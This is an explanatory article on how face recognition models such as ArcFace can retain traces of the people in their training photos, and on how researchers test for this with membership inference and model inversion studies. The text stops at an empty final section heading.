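# Training-data memorisation and privacy leakage in face recognition systems

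## How a face recognition model is trained and what it could keep

Face recognition software checks or establishes who someone is from a picture of their face. People use it to unlock phones, airlines use it to board passengers, and police use it to search for suspects. Current systems use deep neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions of numerical weights. Developers set those weights by running the network on many photographs and correcting it after each batch. The photographs usually show real people, from tens of thousands to tens of millions of them, according to *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), a study by the US National Academies.

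The people in the training photos may never encounter the finished system, but their faces helped to set its weights. The model has memorised a particular person or photo to the extent that it retains information about them that it would lack if the developers had left that person or photo out of the training data.

### One person's photographs

*ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2021), the extended version of a paper first posted in 2018, describes how a training set was built from photos of celebrities. The team searched Google for each name on a list and downloaded the top-ranked pictures, 25 million images of 500,000 people. A detection program then picked out every face larger than 50 by 50 pixels. A search for a name also returns pictures of other people, and in an earlier collection built the same way about half the photos carried the wrong name. The team therefore trained a network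 to find and remove pictures that did not fit with the rest of a person's photos. After merging the result with the earlier collection, they had 11.96 million images of 493,000 people. Each person was stored as a numbered folder of 24 pictures on average, and had no part in any of these steps.

Software then rotates and crops each face to put the eyes, nose and mouth in standard positions, and shrinks the image, typically to 112 by 112 pixels. Single hairs and skin pores disappear at that size, as the National Academies point out, so a model trained on these images cannot retain such fine detail.

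### The backbone and the classification head

During training the network has two parts. The backbone passes the cropped face through many layers of arithmetic to produce an embedding, a list of numbers (512 in ArcFace and many other models). The software scales every embedding to the same length, so only its direction carries information. One can picture the embeddings as points on a sphere, with photos of one person close together and photos of different people far apart. To compare two faces, the software takes the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. The cosine is 1 when the embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

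The classification head exists only to make the backbone learn this arrangement. It holds one vector of 512 numbers for each training identity (a person whose photographs the developers used), including the actor. For each of her photos, the software measures the angle between the photo's embedding and every vector in the head. Training adjusts both the backbone and the vectors until the embeddings of her photos are closer to her vector than to any other, so her vector ends up near the middle of those embeddings. The head can be much bigger than the backbone. A head for a million people takes up about two gigabytes, while the larger of the two backbones trained in *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018) takes up 250 megabytes.

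Their contribution was the score that a photo receives for its own person:

s·cos(θ + m), with s = 64 and m = 0.5

Here θ is the angle between the photo's embedding and the vector for the person in the photo, and the margin m is an extra angle of 0.5 radians, or about 28.6 degrees. Everyone else in the head gets the score s·cos θⱼ, without the margin, where θⱼ is the angle between the photo's embedding and that person's vector. The training procedure raises e to the power of each score, then divides the value for the correct person by the sum over all people. This gives a probability, which training pushes towards 1.

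The factor s is needed because cosines never exceed 1. Without it, a photo lying exactly on its own person's vector, with 10,000 other people's vectors at right angles to it, would get a probability of under 0.03% for the correct person, and training could not bring that probability close to 1. Multiplying the cosines by 64 spreads the scores enough for the correct person to get most of the probability.

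The margin makes it harder for a photo to match the correct person during training. Suppose one of the actor's photos lies 30 degrees from her vector. Without the margin, it would score 64·cos 30°, about 55. With the margin, it scores 64·cos 58.6°, about 33, the same score that a stranger's vector 58.6 degrees away would get. Her vector therefore gets the highest score only if every other vector is more than 58.6 degrees from the photo. As a result, training keeps pulling her photos towards her vector long after the network could have told her from everyone else, and her embeddings end up in a tighter cluster, further from its neighbours.

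Deng and colleagues found that the angle between a photo and its person's vector started at around 90 degrees, as expected from random numbers, and fell to around 30 during training. On a training set of about 10,000 people, photos lay on average 38 degrees from their person's mean embedding with the margin and 50 degrees without it. The margin also tightened the clusters of people in a separate test collection, from 34 degrees to 28. Customers want this because the product has to work on strangers, but it also means that a compact cluster doesn't prove that someone was in the training data.

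ArcFace also reports that, with the margin, a person's vector in the head lay about 14 degrees from the mean of that person's embeddings, compared with 44 degrees without it. This matters for privacy because it makes the head of an ArcFace model close to a list of average faceprints, one for each person in the training data.

### Using the model on other people

After training, the developer normally discards the head, because it can only match faces to the fixed list of people in the training data. *Quantifying Training Membership Information in the Hyperspherical Embedding Geometry of Face Recognition* (Öztürk and Marcel, 2026) describes the usual deployment, in which the system keeps only the backbone, stores the faces it has to recognise as embeddings, and compares embeddings by their inner product, which for vectors of length one is the cosine similarity.

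An enrolled person is anyone a deployed system is set up to recognise, and that person's stored embedding is a template. Enrolled people can be almost entirely different from the training identities because, according to the National Academies, developers usually train in their own laboratories and rarely on data from the place where the system will run.

Face recognition systems compare faces in two ways. In verification, or one-to-one matching, the software compares a new face with one stored reference, as when a phone checks its owner. In identification, or one-to-many matching, it compares the new face with a whole gallery of stored templates or photographs. The Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) classes a US airport check as one-to-many because the system compares a live photo with a database of existing images, such as passport photographs, even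 though the check is meant to confirm that travellers are who they say they are.

Either way, the output is a similarity score, and the operator chooses a threshold above which the score counts as a match. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases misses. Developers use different scales for the scores, some from 0 to 1 and others from 300 to 10,000. According to *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* from NIST, the US standards institute that tests these algorithms, the scores should not be read as probabilities. Identification is the harder task because a search for someone who is not in the gallery succeeds only if all N entries score below the threshold.

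Accuracy depends heavily on the photographs. The National Academies report that the leading 2023 algorithms found the right person in 99.9% of searches of a database of 12 million police mugshots, where the photos were standardised and the subjects cooperative. Verification results also vary by supplier. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that, in a NIST test on border photographs, a newcomer ranked 112th missed about 1% of genuine pairs at a threshold that let through one false match in a million.

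### Where a face can sit, and whose it is

A face can therefore persist in the model's weights, a template, or a stored photograph, and these differ in how easily someone can find and remove it. A template or a photograph is a record that an operator can delete. Within the model, the head has an identifiable column for each training person, but the backbone has no such entry, and whatever it retains of the actor is spread over weights that also tell everyone else apart.

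The people concerned also fall into three groups.

- **Training identities**, such as the actor, whose photos shaped the weights. They may have no template or photo in any system that uses the model.
- **Enrolled people**, such as a phone's owner or an employee with face access to a building. The system holds their templates, and its backbone may have come from a supplier who never saw a picture of them.
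- **People in a searchable database**, whose photographs somebody gathered so that others could look them up. The National Academies note at least one online service that lets anyone search a large gallery of web images collected without explicit consent.

One person can belong to all three groups, and public debate often confuses them. Deleting a database of web photos does not change a model already trained on them, and retraining the model does not delete customers' templates. An attacker can, with some difficulty, turn a template back into an image resembling the original face. This attack, called template inversion, affects enrolled people.

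### What could leak about a training person

There are three things to find out about training identities. One is whether a given person or photo was in the training set, and deciding this from the model's behaviour is called membership inference. The actor would want to know whether the developers used any picture of her, while a photographer with rights in a single portrait would ask only about that picture. The same test can serve an intruder or someone asserting a legal right, and Öztürk and Marcel present it as an auditing tool for people who want a company to erase their data. Their experiments suggest that the signal weakens as the number of people in the training set grows.

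Another is appearance. In model inversion, an attacker reconstructs a likeness of a training person from the trained model.

A model can also keep an advantage in recognising the people it was trained on. Dulhanty and Wong (2020), in *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data*, tested an ArcFace model trained on 93,431 people. They took 1,000 of those people and 1,000 others, with 50 photos each, hid one photo of a person among more than a million pictures of strangers, and searched for it with another photo of the same person. The right picture came first in 79.71% of searches for people in the training data and 75.73% of searches for the others. People in the training data are therefore a little easier to find wherever an operator uses the model, even if nobody extracts anything from it.

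The exact size of that gap is uncertain. Nearly all of it came from women (80.93% against 74.17%), while the figures for men were 78.50% and 77.30%. The two groups being compared also contained different people, so another difference between them could account for part of the result. A cleaner experiment would train the model twice, once with and once without the same people.

### What an outsider can see

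Which of these leaks is a practical danger depends on what the outsider has to work with.

| What the outsider has | How that comes about | What they can try on a training person |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity scores | A matching service returns a number for each pair of photos | Submit several photos of the person and check whether they score unusually alike |
| Embeddings | A service or application hands over the embedding itself | Measure the shape and tightness of the person's cluster |
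| Embeddings, plus s and m | The developer has published the training settings | Also estimate the score the person's photos would have received in training |
| Full weights | The developer has released the model, or someone has copied it | Examine the network's inner workings on a single photo, or work backwards from the weights to a face |

Öztürk and Marcel call the second row black-box access and the third grey-box. A system that answers only "match" or "no match" reveals less than any of the access levels in the table.

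How much an attacker can learn from a model's weights depends heavily on whether they include the head. Deng and colleagues showed in 2021 that they could produce recognisable faces from a trained ArcFace model without a separate image generator. They started with random noise and changed it step by step to raise its score for a chosen training person, while keeping the statistics it produced inside the network close to the averages stored during training. This required the person's vector, which is in the head. They could also drop the head and target any embedding, including that of someone the model had never seen. But to target the actor this way, an attacker must already have an embedding of her, from a photograph or a stolen template, and the resulting face may come more from that embedding than from anything the model memorised. Much of the dispute over reconstruction experiments is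 about how much of the face comes from each source.

### Why it matters to the people in the pictures

People can change a leaked password but not their face. *Biometrics*, a guidance page from the EU's data protection board (EDPB), describes biometric data as sensitive and unique to each person. Dulhanty and Wong add that a camera can capture a face from a distance without the person knowing, and that opting out means wearing a mask or something similar, which also draws attention.

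Dulhanty and Wong examined seven prominent open face recognition training sets released between 2014 and 2018 and found that none had obtained informed consent from the people pictured. Most of the sets consisted of celebrities, but the one with the most people, 672,057, drew on the personal accounts of users of the photo-sharing site Flickr.

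## Why theory expects models to retain some training faces

A Flickr user whose photos were included in a training set could leave a trace in the classification head, the backbone, or both. The argument for the head is simple arithmetic, while the argument for the backbone relies on general reasoning about rare examples and is open to a serious objection.

### The head has an entry for everyone

The ArcFace model that Dulhanty and Wong tested was trained on 93,431 identities. Its classification head stores a column of 512 numbers for each one, about 47.8 million numbers in total, or 191 megabytes at the usual four bytes each. The head has columns only for people in the training set, and each column is the same size however many photos the person appears in.

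Someone with only the backbone and a photo of the actor can compute her embedding but has no list of training people to compare it with. If the developer also publishes the head, they can compare her embedding with all 93,431 columns. Deng and colleagues measured how far apart these columns lie in a model with about 10,000 training people. On average, each column was about 72 degrees from its nearest neighbour, nearly twice the typical distance between a training photo and the centre of its own cluster. A new photo of a training person should therefore land near one column, and a photo of anyone else near none, so the distance to the nearest column should indicate whether someone was in the training set.

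The columns are labelled by number, not by name. If the list matching numbers to names is also public, the head can be used as a directory of the people in the training set. Without that list, an outsider who has a person's photo can still confirm that the person is in the training set.

### Defining memorisation in the rest of the network

The backbone has no columns, so finding out what it retains takes a comparison. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defined the memorisation of a training example as a difference between two probabilities:

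mem = P(correct answer on the example, if it was in the training data) − P(correct answer, if it was left out)

The probabilities are over repeated training runs, because each run starts from different random weights. Feldman suggests calling an example memorised when the difference exceeds some fixed value, such as 0.5.

If the actor has 300 photos in the training set and the developers remove one ordinary portrait, the model will still recognise her in it from the other 299, so the score is close to 0. Another person might have only two photos, one from childhood and one from middle age. The model will probably identify the childhood photo correctly if it was trained on it, and probably get it wrong if it had only the later photo to go by, so the score is close to 1.

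The definition works less well for a whole person. If the developers remove all of someone's photos, her column disappears from the head and the model cannot give the correct answer, so everyone scores close to 1, including the actor with 300 photos. That result concerns only the head. For the backbone, the useful comparison is between how it handles a person's photos when she was in the training data and when she was not.

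### Why rare cases may force memorisation

Feldman starts from the observation that real image collections contain a few common kinds of thing and many rare ones. He treats the data as a mixture of small groups, or subpopulations, and assumes that a learning algorithm does badly on a group until it has seen at least one example from it. The algorithm does not know in advance how common each group is.

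Consider a group that turns up exactly once among n training examples. It may make up roughly 1/n of all cases, so that more examples of it will probably turn up when people use the model. It may also be a freak that will hardly ever recur. A single example looks the same either way. An algorithm that ignores all such examples loses accuracy on the groups that do come back, so an algorithm close to the best possible has to fit them all, freaks included. Feldman proved a bound that puts a price on not doing so:

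error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × (number of once-seen examples the model gets wrong)

Here τ₁ is the average true frequency of a group that has appeared exactly once. Feldman considered a case with 50,000 groups and 50,000 examples, in which the second most common group is half as common as the first, the third a third as common, and so on. About 17% of the examples are the only one from their group. An algorithm that does not fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best possible, which is about 15%. On average, not fitting one of these examples adds about five times as much error as not fitting one from the rarest group.

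The argument also applies to some mislabelled examples. If a search for the actor's name returned a stranger's portrait and the cleaning software missed it, the model may have to memorise the stranger's face as the actor's. The stranger's photo has then influenced the model under the actor's name.

Groups with less data depend more on memorisation. In another of Feldman's examples, with 5,000 groups, capping memorisation at 0.5 raises the error by 1.5 points when there are 50,000 examples and by 3.5 points when there are 10,000. So if a developer limits memorisation, for instance with differential privacy (a mathematical limit on how much one photo or person can affect the result of training), accuracy is likely to fall most for the people with the fewest photos in the data.

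### How much of a photo the model must keep

Feldman's definition concerns only the link between a photo and its label, which in face recognition is a number that identifies the person. A model could memorise that link and keep almost nothing of the photo. In *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020) constructed tasks in which any sufficiently accurate algorithm must encode nearly all the information in a large share of its training examples, including details irrelevant to the task. Their proof covered groups with a single example each.

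Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025), in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, later quantified how the memorisation required changes with more examples. They studied the task of deciding whether a new point belongs to a cluster after seeing n of its members, each described by d numbers. They proved that an accurate algorithm must retain an amount of information about those members at least proportional to d/n. This is on the order of d bits for one example, and about a twentieth as much for 20 examples, spread over all 20. They also found simple algorithms that roughly match this minimum when n is at most about √d, or about 23 for d = 512. In a closely related version of the task, an algorithm needs to memorise almost nothing once n passes roughly √d·log d, or about 140 for d = 512.

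These thresholds fall within the range of photos per person in real training sets. WebFace4M, which Öztürk and Marcel used, has about 19 photos per person, and VGGFace2, another common training set, has about 360. If faces behaved like these clusters, the average person in WebFace4M would be in the range where some memorisation is unavoidable, and the average person in VGGFace2 would be well outside it.

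Feldman and colleagues' bound covers only "excess" information, meaning what the model keeps about particular examples beyond what it must learn about the cluster as a whole. For the actor, the excess would be the lighting and expression in specific photos. Her general appearance is the centre of the cluster, so it does not count as memorisation, although it is probably what she would most want to keep from strangers.

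### Where image classifiers keep it

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the rare-case theory on ordinary image classifiers. They trained 2,000 models, each on a random 70% of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, because training a model without each image in turn would have taken millions of runs. They then gave each image a memorisation score by comparing the models that had seen it with those that had not. About 32% of the images scored 0.3 or more. Removing those images lowered accuracy by 3.4 points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by 2.6, so the memorised images contributed more to accuracy than average, as the theory predicts.

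They also tested where in the network memorisation happens, using CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories. They trained a network once on all the pictures, froze everything except the last layer, and then retrained that layer thousands of times on random subsets. Only 38 pictures had a memorisation score above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network each time. The frozen layers had already placed the unusual pictures close to the others in their category, so the last layer had little left to memorise.

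If face models work the same way as CIFAR-100 models, discarding the head removes the list of training people but leaves most of the memorisation in place. The comparison is loose, because CIFAR-100 has 100 categories with 500 training pictures each, while face models are trained on tens or hundreds of thousands of people with far fewer photos of each.

### What margin losses add

ArcFace's margin strongly pushes a face model to place an unusual picture, such as the actor's childhood photo, close to the person's other photos. Öztürk and Marcel argue that such losses amplify the effect Feldman described. The margin applies only to people in the training set, so a stranger's photos end up close together only as far as what the network learned from other people carries over to her.

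Training can bring the childhood photo into the cluster by teaching the network features that persist from childhood to adulthood, which also help it recognise other people. It can also shift the weights to fit only this image. The loss is the same in both cases. With 1,000 training people, the network can reduce the loss considerably by fitting individuals. With 100,000, it has fewer weights per person, and a general feature reduces the loss on many more photos. General features also tighten the clusters of people outside the training set, so the gap in tightness between their clusters and those of training people should narrow as the training set grows, as it did in Öztürk and Marcel's experiments.

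The angles that Deng and colleagues reported cannot show whether being in the training data makes a person's photos cluster more tightly or more loosely. Strangers' photos were closer to their own centre (28 degrees) than training photos were (38 degrees), which seems to contradict the expectation that training photos cluster more tightly. But the strangers came from a different collection, in which most people have only one photo. When someone has just two photos, each necessarily lies close to the average of the pair.

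### The case against

In Feldman's theorem, memorising rare examples improves accuracy because the same rare groups appear again when the model is used. Few people enrolled in a face recognition system were in its training data, so memorising individual training identities generally does not help the model recognise enrolled people. The theorem therefore does not show that a good face recognition model must memorise individuals. It applies more naturally to rare kinds of photo and face that occur across different people, such as profile views in poor light. Feldman's definition allows this, since his groups need not match any category a human would name. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorising rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of features, which would help it recognise people outside the training set.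 Training still rewards accuracy on the training identities, so a model may memorise individuals even if this does not help it recognise anyone else.

A model that is good at recognising people outside its training data also scores low on Feldman's measure of memorisation for most of its training photos. If it would have placed the actor's portraits close together even without being trained on them, including them changed little. The photos that still score high are the difficult ones and those of people unlike anyone else in the data.

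The size of the network also limits memorisation. Deng and colleagues' 250-megabyte backbone has about 62 million weights, at four bytes each. They trained it on 5.8 million photos of 85,000 people, so it has about 11 weights (43 bytes) per photo and 740 weights per person. An uncompressed 112 by 112 colour image takes up 37,632 bytes, so the backbone cannot be storing more than a small fraction of its training photos as pictures.

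Labels take far less space to store than images. Picking one person out of 85,000 takes about 16 bits, and the 11 weights available per image contain about 350. Feldman cites an experiment in which a standard network learned completely random labels for ImageNet with only 9% error on the training images, which it could do only by memorising them. Feldman and Zhang's ImageNet models also had only about 20 to 30 weights per image and still memorised a good part of the data. The small number of weights per image is therefore strong evidence that a model doesn't store its training photos, but weak evidence against the kind of memorisation that would reveal who was in the training set.

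### What the theory leaves open

None of these results gives the size of the effect in a real face model. The bounds of Feldman and colleagues hold only up to unknown constant factors, so they show how memorisation changes with the number of photos but not how many bits a particular model keeps. They also assume that the data forms neat clusters, and photos of one person at different ages and angles may not form one. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), it is unclear how far such settings carry over to more typical datasets.

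These theoretical results also don't show whether anyone could extract the retained information, since a model may hold traces of a photo that no known method can recover. Wen, Liu and colleagues' *SoK*, a systematic comparison of attacks that try to reconstruct training data, found that researchers had hardly studied the link between memorisation and reconstruction. It also reports that some researchers think model inversion recovers only a typical example of each category, not the actual training images. In a face recognition model, however, each category is a person, so even a typical example would be a likeness of that person.

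## Testing whether a person was in the training set

The theory predicts that a face recognition model behaves differently on people in its training data, but not by how much. Researchers have measured this difference by checking whether models recognise those people better than others, and by trying to work out from a model's behaviour who was in its training set.

### Are training people easier to find?

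Dulhanty and Wong made the first such measurement in their ArcFace search experiment. The right picture came first in 79.71% of searches for people in the training data and 75.73% of searches for others. To form the two groups, they compared the names in VGGFace2, a public collection of 9,131 people, with those in the model's training data. They found that 5,902 names matched and 3,229 did not, then drew 500 men and 500 women at random from each group.

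The gap between people in the training data and everyone else was about as wide when Dulhanty and Wong counted every search that put the right picture in the top ten (90.82% against 86.58%). The difference was 6.2 points for women and 2.3 points for men. The model found men and women from its training data about equally often, but among everyone else it found women less often. Dulhanty and Wong suspect that the training data contained too few women.

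Other differences between the two groups could have produced part of the gap. The training set came from a list of about 100,000 celebrities, so the people missing from it were probably less famous and may have had fewer professional portraits. Both collections came from the web, so some test pictures may also have been training pictures, which the model would recognise more easily than new photos of the same person. Name-matching errors would instead have narrowed the gap, because someone in the training set who was listed under another spelling would have been placed in the outside group.

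Wu, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Identity Overlap Between Face Recognition Train/Test Data*, suspected that many people in LFW, a standard test set of web photos, were also in MS1MV2, a training set of 85,000 people. They used a separate face model to find the two training pictures most similar to each of 12,000 test pictures, and annotators checked all 24,000 pairs. The annotators traced 2,009 LFW people, 46.93% of those they checked, to the training set. To control for fame and photo quality, Wu and colleagues then trained six kinds of model on two training sets of the same size, one with these people and one without.

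Including LFW people in the training set raised average accuracy on three tests that use LFW people by between 0.01 and 0.13 percentage points, or about four more correct answers in every 6,000. These tests are easy. The models only have to decide whether two photos show the same person, and they were already right more than 96% of the time. The effect was larger on harder tests.

The training set also listed some people more than once. Photos of Arnold Schwarzenegger were in three folders, so training pushed the three groups apart as if they showed different men. When Wu and colleagues left such folders unmerged, four of the six models did slightly worse than models that had never seen these people. A model can therefore train on a person without becoming measurably better at recognising them.

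The effect looks much larger at the strict thresholds that border agencies use. In *Contamination at the Operating Point*, Dai, Taha and colleagues (2026) used a celebrity collection to test a model trained on about two million people, and found 88.6% of the collection's people in the training data. When they removed those people from the test, the share of genuine pairs that the model missed rose 3.6 times at a threshold that lets through one false match in 10,000, and 13.9 times at one in a million. Removing the same number of people at random had no such effect.

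Most of this increase comes from the distance between different people's clusters, not from closer matches between photos of the same person. Training had pushed the clusters of people in the training set apart, so few pairs of different people scored as similar. That allowed a lower threshold for the same rate of false matches, and a lower threshold misses fewer genuine pairs. Fame and photo quality could still play a part, since the people left in the test were those missing from a list of two million. But the result suggests that even at that scale, a model keeps a trace of the people it was trained on in how far apart their clusters lie.

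### Judging a person by how tightly their photos cluster

Finding out whether the actor was in the training set requires a test that works on one person, since better recognition on average does not settle it. *User-Level Membership Inference Attack Against Metric Embedding Learning* (Li, Rezaei and Liu, 2022) bases such a test on the observation that the embeddings of a person in the training set lie closer together than a stranger's. The test measures the average distance of a person's embeddings from their centre and the average distance between pairs of them.

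The tester must also know how tight a cluster has to be to count as evidence. Li and colleagues trained "shadow models", which imitate the target model but are trained on data the tester controls. Since the tester knows who was in each shadow model's training set, a small classifier can learn to tell members from non-members, and the tester then applies it to the target model.

Li and colleagues tested whether they could tell who was in a training set, using whole-body photos of pedestrians rather than faces, with 150 people in the training data and 150 outside it. With photos of the members that the developers had not used, the test was right 66.87% of the time on one dataset and 74.27% on another, where guessing would give 50%. With the exact training photos, accuracy rose to 91.73% and 78.07%. Someone could therefore run such a test without knowing which photos the developers used, but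 it would be less accurate.

The test also worked better on people with more training photos. In one collection it identified 45% of members with 8 to 10 training photos and 69% of those with 22 or more. This is compatible with Feldman's account, in which a model needs to memorise each photo less when it has many similar ones, because Feldman's score concerns a single photo and this test concerns the person. Each additional photo gives training another chance to pull the person's whole cluster together.

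Many services return only similarity scores, not embeddings. *FACE-AUDITOR* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents a test for this case. The auditor submits several photos of the actor as references and five more as queries, and collects the similarity scores between the two sets. A classifier trained on shadow models then predicts from these scores whether she was in the training set.

Ten nearly identical photos from one event would get similar scores from any model, so the auditor also measures how similar the original pictures are and gives that measurement to the classifier. Chen and colleagues report that, in a collection of 200 people, this correction raised the AUC from 0.583 to 0.898 for one type of model and from 0.546 to 0.955 for another. AUC is the chance that a test scores a randomly chosen member above a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect.

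The best accuracy was 99%, but the models were very small by current standards. Their feature extractors had four layers, and their training sets contained between 80 and about 2,500 people. On the dataset with the most people, accuracy was between 67% and 74%, and the test wrongly flagged 15% to 20% of non-members. The auditor also had to guess the type of model correctly. With one combination of shadow and target model, accuracy fell to about 50% on all four datasets.

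### Testing a single photo

A photographer with rights in one portrait, or a person who agreed to the use of only some photos, needs a test for individual photos. *Is My Data in Your AI?* (DeAlcala, Morales and colleagues, 2024) presents the Membership Inference Test, or MINT, for an auditor who can see inside the model. The auditor passes a photo through the network and records the numbers its layers produce. A classifier learns to distinguish the records of photos known to be in the training set from those of photos known to be outside it.

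DeAlcala and colleagues tried their membership inference test, MINT, on three large face models, one trained on 5.2 million images and two on 17 million. MINT identified whether a photo was in the training set with up to 90% accuracy. Accuracy was 73% to 87% when it had only 500 known training photos to learn from, and 75% to 78% when its classifier saw only the final embedding.

These figures probably overstate how much the models memorised. Every training photo tested came from the same collection as the rest of that model's training data, and every outside photo came from a different collection. A classifier could do well by learning what kind of photos the makers of MS1MV3, one of the training collections, chose and how they cropped and compressed them. DeAlcala and colleagues reduced this risk by using several outside collections and testing on one that the classifier had never seen.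 That stops the classifier from relying on the look of a particular outside collection, but it could still rely on the look of the training collection.

The results for individual layers add to this suspicion. In the version of MINT that analysed full activation maps, the layer nearest the image did best on its own (86% to 90%) and the deepest layer did worst (73% to 74%). Early layers respond mainly to texture and fine detail, where differences between collections would show up. A cleaner experiment would leave a random part of the collection out of training and use those photos as the non-members.

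In *A Comprehensive Analysis of Factors Impacting Membership Inference*, DeAlcala et al. (2024) reached 87% on another face model, AdaFace, and found that the number of passes through the data, the loss function and dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network in training) all affected detection. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared a photo's features with averages that the network stored during training, in *Inference Attacks Against Face Recognition Model without Classification Layers*. In *Active Membership Inference Test (aMINT)* by DeAlcala, Morales and colleagues (2025), the developer trains the detector together with the model, so the developer must be willing to be audited.

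### 180 models and a fair comparison group

Öztürk and Marcel ran the best-controlled study of this question in July 2026. They trained 180 models, covering every combination of three network depths (34, 50 and 100 layers), three margin losses, four training lengths (5, 10, 20 and 40 passes through the data) and five training-set sizes, from 1,000 people to 205,990. All the photos came from one collection, WebFace4M. For the smaller training sets, they chose people at random and drew the non-members from those left over.

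The random choice removes most of the doubts about Dulhanty and Wong's comparison. Members and non-members should be equally famous on average, and their photos were collected and cropped in the same way. Any systematic difference in how tightly their photos cluster must then come from training.

For each person they computed four statistics from the embeddings of the person's photos:

- the average cosine between every pair of photos;
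- a concentration figure, κ, which rises as the embeddings point more nearly in one direction;
- an estimate of the score the photos would have received in training, which compares each photo with the average of the person's others and then applies the margin (for ArcFace, 64·cos(θ + 0.5));
- an estimate of the training loss, which uses the average embeddings of everyone in the test as a makeshift classification head, and so also reflects how far the person lies from other people.

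The first two need only embeddings, while the two estimates also need the scale and margin the developer used. Öztürk and Marcel also trained a small network to combine all four. The table gives the range of AUCs across the nine pairings of network and loss after 40 passes.

| People in the training set | AUC of the best single statistic | AUC of all four combined |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.99–1.00 | 1.00 |
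| 10,000 | 0.98–0.99 | 0.99–1.00 |
| 50,000 | 0.79–0.86 | 0.85–0.92 |
| 100,000 | 0.64–0.73 | 0.68–0.80 |

Training on more people makes a face recognition model more accurate, but it also makes it harder to tell who was in the training set. The membership test is almost perfect on a model trained on 1,000 people, but such a model is too inaccurate to deploy. In a recognition test on faces from four ethnic groups, the 34-layer ArcFace network had an error rate of 34.6% after training on 1,000 people and 3.9% after training on 100,000.

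Longer training makes it easier to tell who was in the training set. Increasing training from 5 passes over the data to 40 raised the AUC of the average cosine similarity by 0.38 for models trained on 10,000 people and by 0.16 for those trained on 100,000. Across all 180 models, after accounting for the other factors, the number of people and the number of passes each explained at least 89% of the variation in AUC, while network depth explained at most 9% and the choice of loss function at most 4%.

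Training-set membership is still easier to detect in deeper networks when the training set is a realistic size. With 100,000 people, the best single statistic scored 0.64 to 0.65 for the 34-layer networks and 0.71 to 0.73 for the 100-layer ones. Using all four statistics raised the scores to 0.68 to 0.71 and 0.79 to 0.80, respectively. Deeper networks have more weights per person, and developers choose them for their accuracy.

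An outsider may not match these AUCs. An outsider would have to build shadow models, while Öztürk and Marcel trained the combined test on people whose membership they already knew. They held back people but do not describe holding back any photos of training people, so they probably tested members on the photos used in training. Li and colleagues found that new photos gave a weaker signal. However, the four statistics capture only the shape of a cluster, and a method that worked directly on the embeddings might find more.

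Commercial training sets can contain millions of people. If the trend in the table continues, the cluster test would be even weaker at that size, but nobody has measured it with a fair comparison group. Öztürk and Marcel could not do so even at 205,990 people, because training on that many took the whole collection and left no non-members.

### How the comparison group can mislead

Öztürk and Marcel also compared people in their training set with people from eight other collections, and showed how much this distorts the result. One collection has two versions showing the same 500 people, one with only frontal photos and one that adds profile views. None of these people were in the training data, so a sound test should give the same answer for both versions. But switching to the version with profile views had the same effect as raising an AUC from 0.71 to 0.97. This increase of 0.26 is larger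 than the 0.21 above chance that came from training. Degrading the quality of photos in another collection added 0.22.

The test treats a spread-out cluster of embeddings as a sign that the person was not in the training data, so it can miss training people whose photos are blurred or in profile. It can also mistake strangers with clean frontal photos for training people. For the 34-layer ArcFace network, the AUC against frontal-only photos of strangers fell from 0.99 with 10,000 training people to 0.53 with 50,000, then rose to 0.78 with all 205,990. Öztürk and Marcel always report the AUC as a value above 0.5, so the rise most likely means that the difference had reversed, and strangers with clean frontal photos now clustered more tightly than training people with ordinary web photos.

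A membership test therefore depends on its comparison group. The non-members should come from the same source as the members and have similar photos, so that the only systematic difference is that the developers did not train on them. Otherwise, the test could classify an actor with studio portraits as a member even if the model was never trained on her, and classify a private person with a few blurred snapshots as a non-member even if the model was trained on those pictures.

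### What a positive result means for one person

Öztürk and Marcel use 0.71 as the typical AUC for 100,000 people, which means that a random member scores above a random non-member 71% of the time. The chance that someone flagged by the test was in the training set depends on the threshold and on how likely membership was beforehand, so the AUC alone does not give it.

Suppose the scores of members and non-members follow two normal curves of the same width. The AUC then fixes the distance between their centres, d, in standard deviations:

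AUC = Φ(d/√2)

Φ(x) is the share of a normal curve that lies below x standard deviations above its centre. For an AUC of 0.71, d is about 0.78. To flag only 1% of non-members, the auditor must set the threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the non-members' average score. That threshold is 1.54 standard deviations above the members' average, so it flags only about 6% of members.

Among 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, the test flags 61 members and 10 non-members, so about 86% of the people it flags were in the training set. If only 100 of 10,000 people were members, it flags 6 members and 99 non-members, and the share falls to about 6%. The table repeats the calculation for the best combined AUCs at 100,000 and 50,000 people.

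| AUC | Members caught at 1% false alarms | Chance that a flagged person was a member, at even odds | The same, if 1 in 100 was a member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 6% | 86% | 6% |
| 0.80 | 13% | 93% | 11% |
| 0.92 | 37% | 97% | 27% |

The probability that the actor was in the training set may be high even before any test. About 65% of the VGGFace2 celebrities whom Dulhanty and Wong checked were on the training list. A positive result at an AUC of 0.71 would raise the probability from 65% to about 92%, and a negative one would lower it only to 64%. The starting probability is far lower for an ordinary person. If a model's training data held two million people drawn evenly from the world's population, it would include about one person in 4,000, and a positive result would raise the probability to only about 0.15%.

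Real scores may not follow normal curves, and the result at a 1% false-alarm rate depends on the tails of their distributions. A few people with unusually tight clusters might be easy to identify as members even when the AUC is modest. Öztürk and Marcel report AUCs rather than the share of members caught at a low false-alarm rate, so their study does not show how many such people there are.

### Using the tests as an audit

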